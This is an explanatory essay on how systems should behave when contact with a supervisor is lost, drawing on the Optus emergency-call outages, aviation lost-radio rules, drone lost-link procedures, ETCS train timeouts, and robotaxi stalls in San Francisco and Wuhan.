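These methods fail if the heartbeat comes from a part that still works after the essential part has stopped. This happened on a large scale in Australia, where the emergency number is 000 (Triple Zero).

A phone mast continuously broadcasts a signal that nearby phones use to find the network, and phones in effect treat this signal as a heartbeat. When a phone's own network is unavailable, the phone should place an emergency call through any other carrier's network in range, which the industry calls "camp-on". But a call also needs the core network, the central equipment that routes it. If a mast loses its connection to the core but keeps broadcasting, phones cannot detect the failure and may keep trying to call through that mast instead of switching to another carrier. To prevent this, the mast should "wilt", or stop offering phones any connection,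 so that they can detect the loss and switch.

At 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, Optus, Australia's second-largest carrier, lost its mobile, internet and fixed-line services nationwide. Optus told the regulator about the effect on emergency calls at 7:02, almost three hours later, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. Davis (2024) reports in *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability* that about 2,700 Triple Zero calls did not get through, although the first count was 228.

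Richard Bean, who reviewed the outage for the government, found that Optus's 4G and 5G masts shut down, or "wilted", but its older 3G masts did not, and phones kept trying to use them (ABC News, *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information*, 2024). The Minister for Communications (2024) also attributed the failed emergency calls mainly to 3G masts that did not wilt. A phone that lost its 4G signal could therefore still find a 3G signal that could not connect its call.

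Bean recommended a legal duty to wilt masts. The Australian Government (2024) agreed but acknowledged that the same circumstances might not recur once carriers had closed their 3G networks. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, wrote the duty into its *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Amendment Determination 2025 (No. 1)* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. If a mast loses all connectivity to its carrier's core network and the carrier cannot deliver emergency calls, the carrier must wilt the mast and keep it off until the connection and emergency calling both work again. The duty does not apply if the mast is also connected to another carrier's core network and emergency calls go through that network.

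The determination does not specify how many seconds a mast should wait before it wilts. A mast that wilted at every brief interruption would repeatedly cut off its customers, so carriers must choose a timeout, just as the designer of the vehicle must. Engineers may also need remote access to masts while the core is down. Critical Comms' *ACMA approves new rules to strengthen Triple Zero* reports that a later industry code requires carriers to keep remote access to their network management tools if the core fails.

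### A failure that wilting would not have prevented

Optus had another long outage on 18 September 2025, six weeks before the wilting rule took effect, but the mechanism was different. Nokia, which does network operations work for Optus, was upgrading a firewall. Its engineers locked a gateway that carried voice calls without first diverting the traffic. According to Kerry Schott's review for the Optus board, as reported in TelSoc's *News and Events*, ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected through other gateways. But each emergency call needed a new registration attempt, and most of these attempts failed.

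In the Optus outage, 605 callers tried to reach Triple Zero over almost 14 hours, and 455 of them (about 75%) failed. Of the 150 who got through, 84 did so by another path within Optus and 66 by camping on to another carrier. Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) links two deaths to the outage, while the federal communications department, DITRDCSA (2025), links three.

The wilting rule would not have required Optus to switch off these masts even if it had already been in force, because ordinary calls were still going through and the masts had not lost all connectivity to the core. Only the path for emergency calls had failed. Phones still received a signal from the masts, so they could not detect the failure.

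Another timeout, which Optus had shortened, appears to have made camp-on less likely to succeed, according to TelSoc's account. Optus let a phone actively try to connect an emergency call for 10 seconds, down from 600, while other carriers allowed between 150 and 600. Optus made the change because some Google Pixel 6A phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call, and it wanted phones to retry sooner.

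Laboratory tests in Schott's review suggest how this happened. Apple phones that received a rejection within the 10 seconds typically tried a second address, and often succeeded. When no response came for 10 to 12 seconds, phones began looking for a 3G network, which no longer existed. Some connected to another carrier after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Phones therefore recovered faster after an explicit rejection than after no response. Optus has returned the timer to 600 seconds, but Schott called for further investigation, so the timer probably contributed but has not been confirmed as a cause.

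Even a successful camp-on can exceed the time budget, because callers will only wait so long. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* quotes Schott as doubting that people in an emergency will wait that long on a silent line. The government and the carriers responded with a public campaign in August 2026. iTnews' *Feds and telcos tell customers 000 camp-on delays can last* reports that the campaign tells callers to stay on the line for up to 60 seconds. This advice may save some calls, but it does not shorten the delay for someone who has stopped breathing.

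### Why nobody noticed for 13 hours

The first alert came within minutes of Nokia starting work, and its staff assumed the work had caused it. A second alert came about half an hour later. Optus staff asked whether it was related to the firewall, but nobody investigated further. Optus counted Triple Zero calls for the whole country, which hid a failure in a few states. Five customers reported the fault between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., but the staff who took their calls were following a script about immediate danger and did not escalate the reports.

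Optus tested Triple Zero only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m., Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway, which restored service within minutes.

Telstra, the carrier whose staff answer Triple Zero calls, did not notice the outage either. In iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, Telstra explains that 66 extra calls over 14 hours, spread across several states, did not stand out. It also saw no discernible drop in calls from Optus. Emergency calls arrive irregularly, so a missing call leaves no obvious gap, unlike a missing heartbeat. This also helps explain why early counts can be so wrong. DITRDCSA first heard of up to ten failed calls in September 2025 and later of more than 600, a figure that apparently included the callers who eventually got through.

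Schott blamed a lack of care and discipline, and called it astounding that staff could overlook alerts because of the upgrade. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) objects that alerts are often ambiguous and that the review did not examine why the engineers' decisions made sense to them at the time. One engineer had isolated the firewall as a precaution, which helped cause the outage. The objection is strong because telling staff to be more careful will not help them recognise a real alarm among many false ones.

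If Optus had made an automatic emergency test call through each gateway every five minutes, three failures in a row would have revealed the fault in about 15 minutes. Such a call is a heartbeat that follows the same path as a real emergency call, so it fails when that path is broken. Carriers would need to arrange the tests with Telstra so that the calls did not occupy emergency operators.

Australian carriers must now take reasonable steps to test both ordinary emergency calls and camp-on, but ACMA's determination sets no interval between tests. Bean had recommended comprehensive tests every six months. Six-monthly tests could reveal that a particular phone model cannot camp on, but they would probably miss a gateway that someone locks one night and unlocks the next afternoon.

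In July 2026, ACMA (2026) took Optus to the Federal Court over the September 2025 outage, alleging that Optus had breached two legal obligations 1,005 times. On 11 September 2026, another Optus fault disrupted voice calls in three states for 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026). The wilting rule had been in force for ten months, but the fault still blocked 46 Triple Zero calls, as Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reports.

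## Rules agreed in advance for acting without contact

An expired timeout shows only that nobody has answered. The system may then do only what it was authorized in advance to do. Whoever grants that authority has to specify who may act, what they may do, what must happen first, and when the permission ends. For example, a hospital could let the senior nurse on a ward give one dose of a named painkiller if the doctor on call has not answered two calls in fifteen minutes. The permission ends when the nurse has given the dose or the doctor answers.

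A doctor who knows this rule can work out what may have happened while she was out of reach, so she will check the patient's chart before ordering another dose. In aviation, other people's safety depends on predicting in this way what someone out of contact will do.

### The US rule for aircraft that lose radio contact

Pilots in cloud cannot see other aircraft, so they fly under instrument flight rules, and air traffic controllers keep them apart by giving instructions over the radio. If one aircraft's radio fails, the controller can still move the others out of its way if he knows where it will go. Under section 91.185 of the US aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *IFR operations*, a pilot who can see well enough to fly by eye when the radio fails, or who reaches clear air later, must continue by eye and land as soon as practicable. Otherwise she continues towards her destination,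 and the rule fixes her route, altitude and timing.

A clearance is a controller's permission to fly a particular route as far as a named point, the clearance limit. A pilot who loses contact follows the route in her last clearance. If the controller was steering her with compass headings, called vectors, she flies straight to the point or route they were meant to bring her to. If she has no assigned route, she takes the one the controller told her to expect or, if he mentioned none, the one she filed before departure.

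On each segment of the route, a pilot who has lost radio contact flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one the controller assigned, the minimum for instrument flight, and any the controller told her to expect. This keeps her clear of the ground because she never flies below the minimum.

The timing depends on whether an approach to the airport begins at the pilot's clearance limit. If one does, she starts her descent as close as possible to the time at which the controller told her to expect further clearance. If she was given no such time, she uses her estimated time of arrival, calculated from the flight time she filed or later amended with the controller. If no approach begins at the limit, she leaves it at the expected time, or as soon as she reaches it if she was given no time. She then flies to a point where an approach begins and starts her descent as close as possible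 to her estimated time of arrival.

### One flight under the rule

Suppose a pilot takes off at 10:00 with a filed flight time of an hour and a half, so her estimated time of arrival is 11:30. She is cleared to fly at 7,000 feet through a point called MAPLE to her clearance limit, BIRCH. The controller has told her to expect 8,000 feet after MAPLE, further clearance at 11:05, and then a route through ASPEN to CEDAR, where the approach begins. Her radio fails at 10:32, while she is in cloud and the controller is directing her around slower traffic and back to MAPLE.

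| Segment | Source of the route | Minimum | Last assigned | Expected | She flies at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To MAPLE | Vector | 5,000 ft | 7,000 ft | none yet | 7,000 ft |
| MAPLE to BIRCH | Assigned | 6,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 8,000 ft | 8,000 ft |
| BIRCH to ASPEN | Expected | 10,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 8,000 ft | 10,000 ft |
| ASPEN to CEDAR | Expected | 5,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 8,000 ft | 8,000 ft |

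She reaches BIRCH at 10:55 and circles until 11:05. She reaches CEDAR at 11:20, circles until 11:30, then descends and lands. If the controller had not mentioned a route beyond BIRCH, she would have flown the one she filed. If he had not given her a time to expect further clearance, she would have left BIRCH at 10:55 but still waited at CEDAR until 11:30.

The pilot circles for twenty minutes, which burns fuel and doesn't benefit her, but it lets the controller use the airspace below her at CEDAR until shortly before 11:30 and know when to clear it.

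*Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, part of the Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, states that controllers assume a pilot who has lost radio contact is following section 91.185. The pilot should also set her transponder, the device that answers radar, to code 7600 and keep trying other ways to make contact. The manual calls it "virtually impossible" to write rules for every situation. The pilot decides whether the loss of radio is an emergency. If it is, she may depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, for example to fly around a thunderstorm.

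The rule makes a pilot's actions less predictable if she finds clear air, because the controller may not know where she intends to land. IFATCA's *Communication Failure Policy Review* (2025), a working paper from the international federation of controllers' associations, points out that a controller who guesses wrong may steer other aircraft closer to her.

### Drones that lose their control link

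Before takeoff, a drone's operator has to program what it will do if its control link fails. GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2012), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes the usual sequence. The drone hovers or circles for a set time to regain the link, and if that fails, it flies home or ends its flight where it is. Each flight permit had its own procedure, so air traffic controllers needed a copy of the procedure to know what a particular drone would do.

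FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) said a drone's lost-link procedure must include at least its route, the points where it will circle, its altitudes, how people will communicate, and where to end the flight if recovery is not feasible. Controllers must have these details at their desks in the simplest form. A drone can report a lost link with a dedicated transponder code, 7400, although some models still used 7600. If the drone departs from its programmed procedure, controllers follow the FAA's emergency rules.

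On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing more than a tonne, at Patuxent River in Maryland. FlightGlobal (2010) reports that operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after takeoff. It was programmed to return to base if this happened, but it flew 20 nautical miles (37 km) the wrong way, into restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. A Navy spokesman said the aircraft was about 40 miles from the city, according to NBC4 Washington's *Rogue Navy Aircraft Entered Restricted Air Space*.

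The Navy blamed a software fault. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was starting its lost-link routine, and that the helicopter then abandoned the routine and flew on. If so, the fault lay in the changeover, when the aircraft was neither fully under remote control nor fully autonomous. A test that cut the link and watched the helicopter fly home would probably have missed it. To find it, testers would have had to send commands at many different instants during the changeover.

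Two other safeguards did work. The helicopter signaled to air traffic control that it had lost contact, and Navy staff stayed in touch with the FAA. The Register also describes an MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan that did not follow its lost-link routine. A US fighter shot it down before it could cross the border.

Whether controllers know a drone's procedure may matter more than which procedure it follows. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively had twelve retired controllers manage simulated traffic near Los Angeles that included one drone. In different runs, the drone turned back one minute after losing its link, turned back after eight minutes, kept to its planned course, made an emergency landing because of an oil fault, or had no problem at all. The researchers found no significant differences in safety, efficiency or workload.

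This is weak evidence that the procedures are equally safe, since twelve controllers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Aircraft came too close an average of 0.83 times per run when the drone turned back after one minute, and 0.46 times when it made the emergency landing. The controllers had also been told beforehand what drones generally do after losing a link, and the drone's operator spoke to them during each emergency. None of them handled a drone that departed from its program, as the Fire Scout had.

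### Trains that stop receiving radio messages

Trains can stop, so their rule can be much shorter. On lines that use the radio-based form of the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre sends each train permission to run as far as a certain point, and the train's computer brakes if the driver is about to pass it. A train that loses radio contact can therefore continue for a while on the permission it already has. The danger is that the centre cannot withdraw this permission if conditions change, for example if a landslip blocks the line ahead.

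ETCS limits how old that permission may become. *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry from the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), defines a setting for the longest time a train may go without a safe message from the control centre before it reacts. The body in charge of the track chooses this and other "national values" for its own lines, as RSSB's *National Values Standard* explains for Great Britain. DB Netz (2022), which then ran most of Germany's railway lines, set the limit at 40 seconds. After that, the train automatically applies its service brakes, which it uses for ordinary stops.

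A train travelling at 250 km/h covers about 2.8 kilometres in 40 seconds. The German 40-second clock starts when the control centre creates a message, not when the train receives it, so if a message takes 15 seconds to arrive, the train has 25 seconds left before it brakes. If the clock started on receipt, a slow radio link could deliver old permissions that looked new.

### What such rules need

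Both sides have to know the same rule, and in Europe they no longer always do. On 1 May 2025 the EU changed its lost-radio procedure while the UK kept its own. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Radio Communication Failure Procedures* (2025), an aircraft that has lost radio contact under instrument flight rules in the EU generally keeps its last assigned speed and level for 20 minutes after setting transponder code 7600, unless the minimum safe altitude is higher. In the UK, the period is 7 minutes.

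At 450 knots, an aircraft flies almost 100 nautical miles in the 13 minutes between the two limits. A UK controller could therefore expect a crew following the EU rule to begin a planned climb almost 100 miles before it does. The EU also has a new code, 7601, for pilots who stay in clear air. If a pilot sets it in UK airspace, the aircraft's label on the controller's screen will not flash. The Civil Aviation Authority considers its existing guidance enough to prevent any added risk, but it alerted controllers that foreign crews might follow the wrong rule.

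ETCS avoids much of this problem because the track equipment sends the national values to the train, so the driver does not have to remember that the next country allows a different period without contact. According to ERA's *SUBSET-054* (2023), these values stay valid until the train receives new ones, often at a national border.

The rule also has to cover the whole silence, from the first missed message until contact returns or the system reaches a safe state. The US lost-radio rule runs as far as the approach to landing, and the German train setting ends with braking. A drone told only to circle until the link returned would eventually run out of fuel. Gaps at the start of the silence are easier to overlook. An airline pilot writing for AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, complains in *The problem with lost com procedures* that nothing defines when a pilot has truly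 lost contact. Short silences are common, for example when a controller is busy on another frequency.

The pilot and the controller may also discover the failure at different times. IFATCA therefore wants every procedure to include a minimum time during which the aircraft keeps to its clearance. The controller can use that time to notice the silence and move other aircraft away.

Finally, the rule has to permit deviations in an emergency, because no one can foresee everything when writing it. A pilot can judge a thunderstorm for herself, but a drone may be unable to, so its designers have to list the emergencies in advance and program a response to each, including where to end the flight.

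### Attackers who cause the silence

An attacker who knows the rule for lost contact can jam the radio to trigger it. GAO warned in 2012 that civilian drones used unencrypted GPS signals and that their control links were open to deliberate interference because they used unprotected radio frequencies. Someone who jammed the control link and sent false GPS signals might make a drone fly somewhere other than home. Comparing the GPS position with data from the drone's motion sensors would make this harder.

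An attacker can trigger these rules deliberately by jamming the radio, and how serious this is depends on what he gains. An airliner whose radio is jammed in cloud continues to its destination by a route the controller can predict, which is of little use to a hijacker. Jamming a train's radio stops the train, which protects the passengers from a collision but gives a saboteur the delay he wanted. ETCS can counter this only with a more robust radio link.

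The objection that such rules give people a reason to block contact is much stronger when silence gives someone powers they do not normally have. Suppose a clerk may approve payments of up to $50,000 whenever the finance manager does not answer. A dishonest clerk could then approve a fraudulent payment by having a friend keep the manager's phone busy. The company should give the clerk less authority when the manager cannot be reached than when the manager is available, perhaps only enough to pay regular suppliers amounts already agreed. Instructions for an AI model should likewise permit less when its overseer is absent. The US lost-radio rule for pilots mostly meets this standard, since its routes come from earlier instructions or the filed flight plan.

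### Rules that are out of date

The international lost-radio procedure dates from 1948, and IFATCA finds its basic principles unchanged. The US rule seems to be written for a single aircraft that has lost its radio. In April 2025, radar and radios failed on the ground at Newark, one of the airports serving New York. A pilot writing for AOPA, whose flight had to divert, asks what would happen if several aircraft had filed the same arrival time for the same point. They could all follow the rule correctly and reach that point at the same time.

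Controllers and pilots need a separate plan for failures on the ground, because adding more detail to the single-aircraft rule would not fix this defect. AOPA reports that the FAA was working on such a plan with airlines and pilots' unions.

Regulators are also revising the procedure for single aircraft. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, is considering letting pilots who lose radio contact return to their departure airport or divert to an alternative named in the flight plan. The Civil Aviation Authority expects new international rules to take effect in November 2028. More options help the crew, but IFATCA notes that a controller who does not know which one a pilot has chosen must keep other aircraft well clear of all of them. The crew could tell the controller by satellite phone, text link or cabin Wi-Fi. When none of these works, a better rule may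 be less safe than the old one if only some pilots and controllers have learned it.

### Permissions that people stretch

Someone with permission to act in an emergency may be tempted to call every inconvenience an emergency. Another article from AOPA describes losing the radio in cloud as a potential emergency, in which pilots can do whatever they think necessary for a safe outcome. The regulation in the 2012 edition of FAA's *Emergency Procedures* is narrower, allowing departures from a clearance only to the extent the emergency requires. The pilot must also tell controllers about the departure as soon as possible and get a new clearance. Going around a thunderstorm would qualify, but skipping the wait at CEDAR to save ten minutes would not.

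Equipment can enforce some of these limits. ETCS has a "Staff Responsible" mode, in which the driver rather than the system is responsible for checking that the line is clear. DB Netz set no limit on how far a train may travel in this mode, but it capped the speed at 40 km/h on its radio-controlled lines, so a driver there who overuses the mode is still held to a low speed.

Judgements such as whether a storm was dangerous enough to avoid are harder to automate, so someone has to review them afterwards. A harsh review can make matters worse. IFATCA reports that some countries send military jets to intercept silent airliners, and that operators and even pilots have faced demands to help pay for the interceptions. It warns that this could discourage crews from reporting a radio failure or following the procedure. Reviewers should ask whether departing from the procedure was reasonable given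 what the pilot knew, and penalise only people who used the emergency as an excuse.

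## Driverless cars that stop and wait for remote help

A driverless taxi normally drives without asking anyone's permission. It requests help only when its software is unsure, for example when a police officer is waving traffic through a red light. Remote assistance staff then look at the situation from a distance and answer the car's questions. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the "fleet response" agents who do this at Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. These agents advise the car but do not drive it.

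A driverless car that requests remote help and gets no response has lost its escalation route, even if its brakes, sensors and radio all work. Its fallback state is usually to stand still. A stationary car may be harmless for an hour beside a quiet kerb, but in the middle of a junction it can delay an ambulance within a minute.

### The minimal risk condition

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the levels of driving automation in J3016. At level 3, a human driver must take over when the system signals. At level 4, which robotaxi companies claim for their cars, the system must operate without a driver in the places and conditions it was built for. If a level 4 car cannot or should not finish its trip, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

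Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argued in a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) that this definition sets no minimum standard. J3016 lets the condition vary with the fault, the system's design and the surroundings, so a car that can only stop in its current lane seems to comply by doing so. Smith objects that this makes level 4 circular, because any system that reliably stops somewhere would qualify, including systems that engineers have long given as examples of level 3.

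Smith called the best state this particular driving system can reach the "attainable" condition, and the state a properly working system could reach, given the rest of the vehicle and the road, the "expected" condition. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could get to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane satisfies both. If hitting a deer destroys the car's sensors, the system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is then the attainable condition but falls short of the expected one, and Smith would count it as a failure of the driving system.

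Smith admits that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, since a brake actuator could belong to either. A car that stands in an open road waiting for remote help is easier to classify, because nothing is wrong with the vehicle or the road.

The latest version of the standard appears to be SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It added terms for remote support but set no minimum requirement. Smith was still calling for one in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. He also warned that the term "minimal risk condition" might soon become "mitigated risk condition", a change he regrets.

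The definition also applies only once a trip cannot or should not continue, so it leaves out a car that is waiting for an answer and is still meant to continue. Unless its designers set a timeout, that car can stand in a live lane indefinitely without having to look for a better place to stop.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. That was nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

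Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) adds that a car may occasionally ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, a precaution from the company's early days. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply.

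At first Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) gave figures to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied with its own dispatch records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The following sequence comes from the two filings.

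| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
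| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car then blocks a fire crew |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher asking Waymo to move that car is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that the company logged as needing outside help. Several later accounts misreported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The city identified 42 separate incidents that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks many more went unrecorded because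 its staff were busy.

These figures don't show how long the cars stood, because a two-minute stop and a forty-minute stop each count once. The county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reports that Waymo declined at a hearing in March to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo also has a telephone hotline for police, firefighters and dispatchers, and it failed at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One was on hold for most of a 53-minute call. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests from its cars. This makes it a common-cause failure, because the power cut overloaded both the cars' channel for requesting help and the hotline the city used to report problems with them.

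Waymo had already had a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called its hotline five times during an emergency without an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after Mayor Daniel Lurie sent a text. In December, Lurie again contacted Waymo's leadership himself. According to an article carried by Lightsource, his call may have led the company to take its cars off the streets.

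### Whose fault it was

Smith wrote before Waymo had explained what happened, and he labelled his explanations as speculation. The power cut might have brought down wireless networks and kept advice from reaching the cars, or the cars might have received advice and rejected it as unsafe. Waymo might also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were more than its staff could handle. Smith also saw in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have needed to free them in a particular order.

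Waymo's account supports the idea that the queue of requests was overloaded. It doesn't mention a loss of wireless contact, whether any cars rejected advice, or how agents chose which request to answer first.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the software in the cars did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

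Koopman and Waymo therefore largely agree about the mechanism, but they disagree about whether the company should have foreseen the problem. Two days after the power cut, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that it was "not an edge case", since California often loses power. Waymo still called it a novel challenge in its January filing.

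Koopman and Cummings have the better case. Waymo knew that its cars sometimes request help at dark traffic signals, and a power cut darkens many signals at once, so it could have estimated the surge in requests in advance. Waymo can fairly argue that suspending the service at noon would have looked excessive because its cars had coped for the first five hours, but this does not justify taking 55 minutes to suspend it after requests rose.

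### How the queue grows

An example of an overloaded help desk shows why those minutes mattered. Suppose a company has 60 agents on duty and each answers two requests a minute, for a total of 120. On an ordinary evening, its cars send 100 requests a minute and rarely wait. A power cut then raises demand to 150 a minute, 30 more than the agents can handle.

Each minute, 30 more requests arrive than the agents can answer, so after ten minutes 30 × 10 = 300 cars are waiting. At 120 requests per minute, the agents need 300/120 = 2.5 minutes to clear that queue before they can answer a new request. The queue reaches 240 cars after eight minutes, and from then on every new request waits more than two minutes, which makes the stop long enough to count in California's statistics.

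The agents' capacity is only 20% below demand, but the delay grows for as long as the shortage lasts and continues after the surge ends. If demand drops back to 100 a minute after those ten minutes, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another 15 minutes to clear. Suspending the service may not reduce demand straight away either, because cars on their way to a depot still have to cross dark junctions. This may partly explain why reports in San Francisco peaked after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

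The queue cannot grow forever, since a waiting car sends no new requests, but by the time this limits demand, a large part of the fleet is stopped in the road. Real queues can be worse than this one if cars block each other, because an agent may answer a car that cannot move until the car in front gets its own answer.

The company could hire 15 more agents, which would raise capacity to 150, or get the same result by making one request in five unnecessary. It could also answer the most urgent requests first. If 30 of the 300 waiting cars are blocking main roads or emergency vehicles, the agents can deal with all of them in 15 seconds, and the other cars wait only slightly longer. The designers could also give each car a timeout, after which it turns away from the junction or parks at the kerb if it can do so without help. Waymo's filing describes no such timeout and says that the cars wait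 until an agent deals with their request.

### More decisive driving

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote staff. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context and lets them cross dark junctions "more decisively". An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. With this alert, Waymo might have noticed the surge soon after 5 p.m. and acted before the queue grew long. SFCTA reports that the company has also introduced a form of triage.

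The blackout setting in effect lets the cars cross without confirmation. Its safety depends on how often agents used to stop a car from making a mistake. This can't be determined from the 7,000 successful crossings, because Waymo has not said how many of them an agent had confirmed. The check added delay and little safety if agents almost always approved the crossing, but if they refused one in fifty, the change could put cars in front of traffic that is not going to stop.

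Police officers directed traffic by hand at some of the dark junctions in December. A car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop must also notice and obey the officer. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company issued a recall in November 2026 over the way its cars handled closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. One car had tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Both problems show what can go wrong when a car proceeds confidently after misreading the road, though neither shows that the blackout update was a mistake.

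The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026) reports that Waymo tracked a storm on 18 November 2026, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at around 11 a.m. These precautions were closer to what Koopman had recommended. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere. The smaller fleet probably meant fewer stranded cars, although nobody knows how many there would otherwise have been.

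### When moving is the greater danger

Smith's minimum standard would require a working car that cannot continue to leave the traffic lane. A collision in San Francisco two years before the power cut shows that leaving the lane can be more dangerous than staying in it.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the car's data for Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, and found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but after this crash the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise later recalled its fleet to change how the cars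 respond to a collision.

In San Diego in November 2026, a Waymo car stopped on a railway track as the barriers came down, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, which cites the local station CBS8. After its two passengers got out, the empty car reversed through a barrier instead of staying stopped, breaking its rear window. Nobody was hurt. Staying on the track would have been far worse if a train had come.

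No single rule, such as "stop where you are" or "get out of the lane", would have been right in both cases. The Cruise car needed to detect whether someone was underneath it, and the Waymo car needed to detect that it was on a railway. Designers can reasonably make leaving the lane the default, as Smith proposes, if they add an exception for any collision in which the car cannot locate everyone nearby. After such a collision, the car should stay still until a person has checked. A fast response from remote assistance is then more important, because the car may be blocking the road at the scene of an injury.

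### Wuhan and the limits of standing still

The cars in San Francisco could still drive, and most eventually did. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped all over Wuhan and could not move. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026), and attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure. They gave no further explanation at the time, so it is unclear whether the fault was in the cars, the network or a central computer.

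Some cars stopped on elevated roads. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man who spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of a ring road while lorries sped past on both sides. He called for help from the screen in the back seat, but the calls repeatedly disconnected. The doors opened, as GDN Online reported, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic. Police said nobody was hurt, although Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars being hit from behind.

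A car stopped on a fast road is not in a safe state, because the people inside remain in danger while it stands there. The passengers had also lost their own escalation route. A fallback has to work without the central system. For example, each car could carry a simple backup controller that steers it to the nearest shoulder, and a telephone link that doesn't pass through the same servers. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China's regulators responded by stopping companies from adding cars to their fleets. This limits how many cars the next failure can stop, but it doesn't help the passengers inside them.

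Waiting can also drain the battery a car needs to move again. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idled in holiday gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 until their batteries ran out. A car with a flat battery needs a tow truck even if a remote agent answers quickly. A waiting car should leave for a parking place while it still has enough charge to reach one, as a drone does when it flies home.

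### California's rules on emergency contact

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and give them access to a manual override. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set standards for remote staff and require companies to report cars that become immobilised. Some of these duties come from a 2024 law, AB 1777, whose provisions on emergency contact took effect on 1 July 2026.

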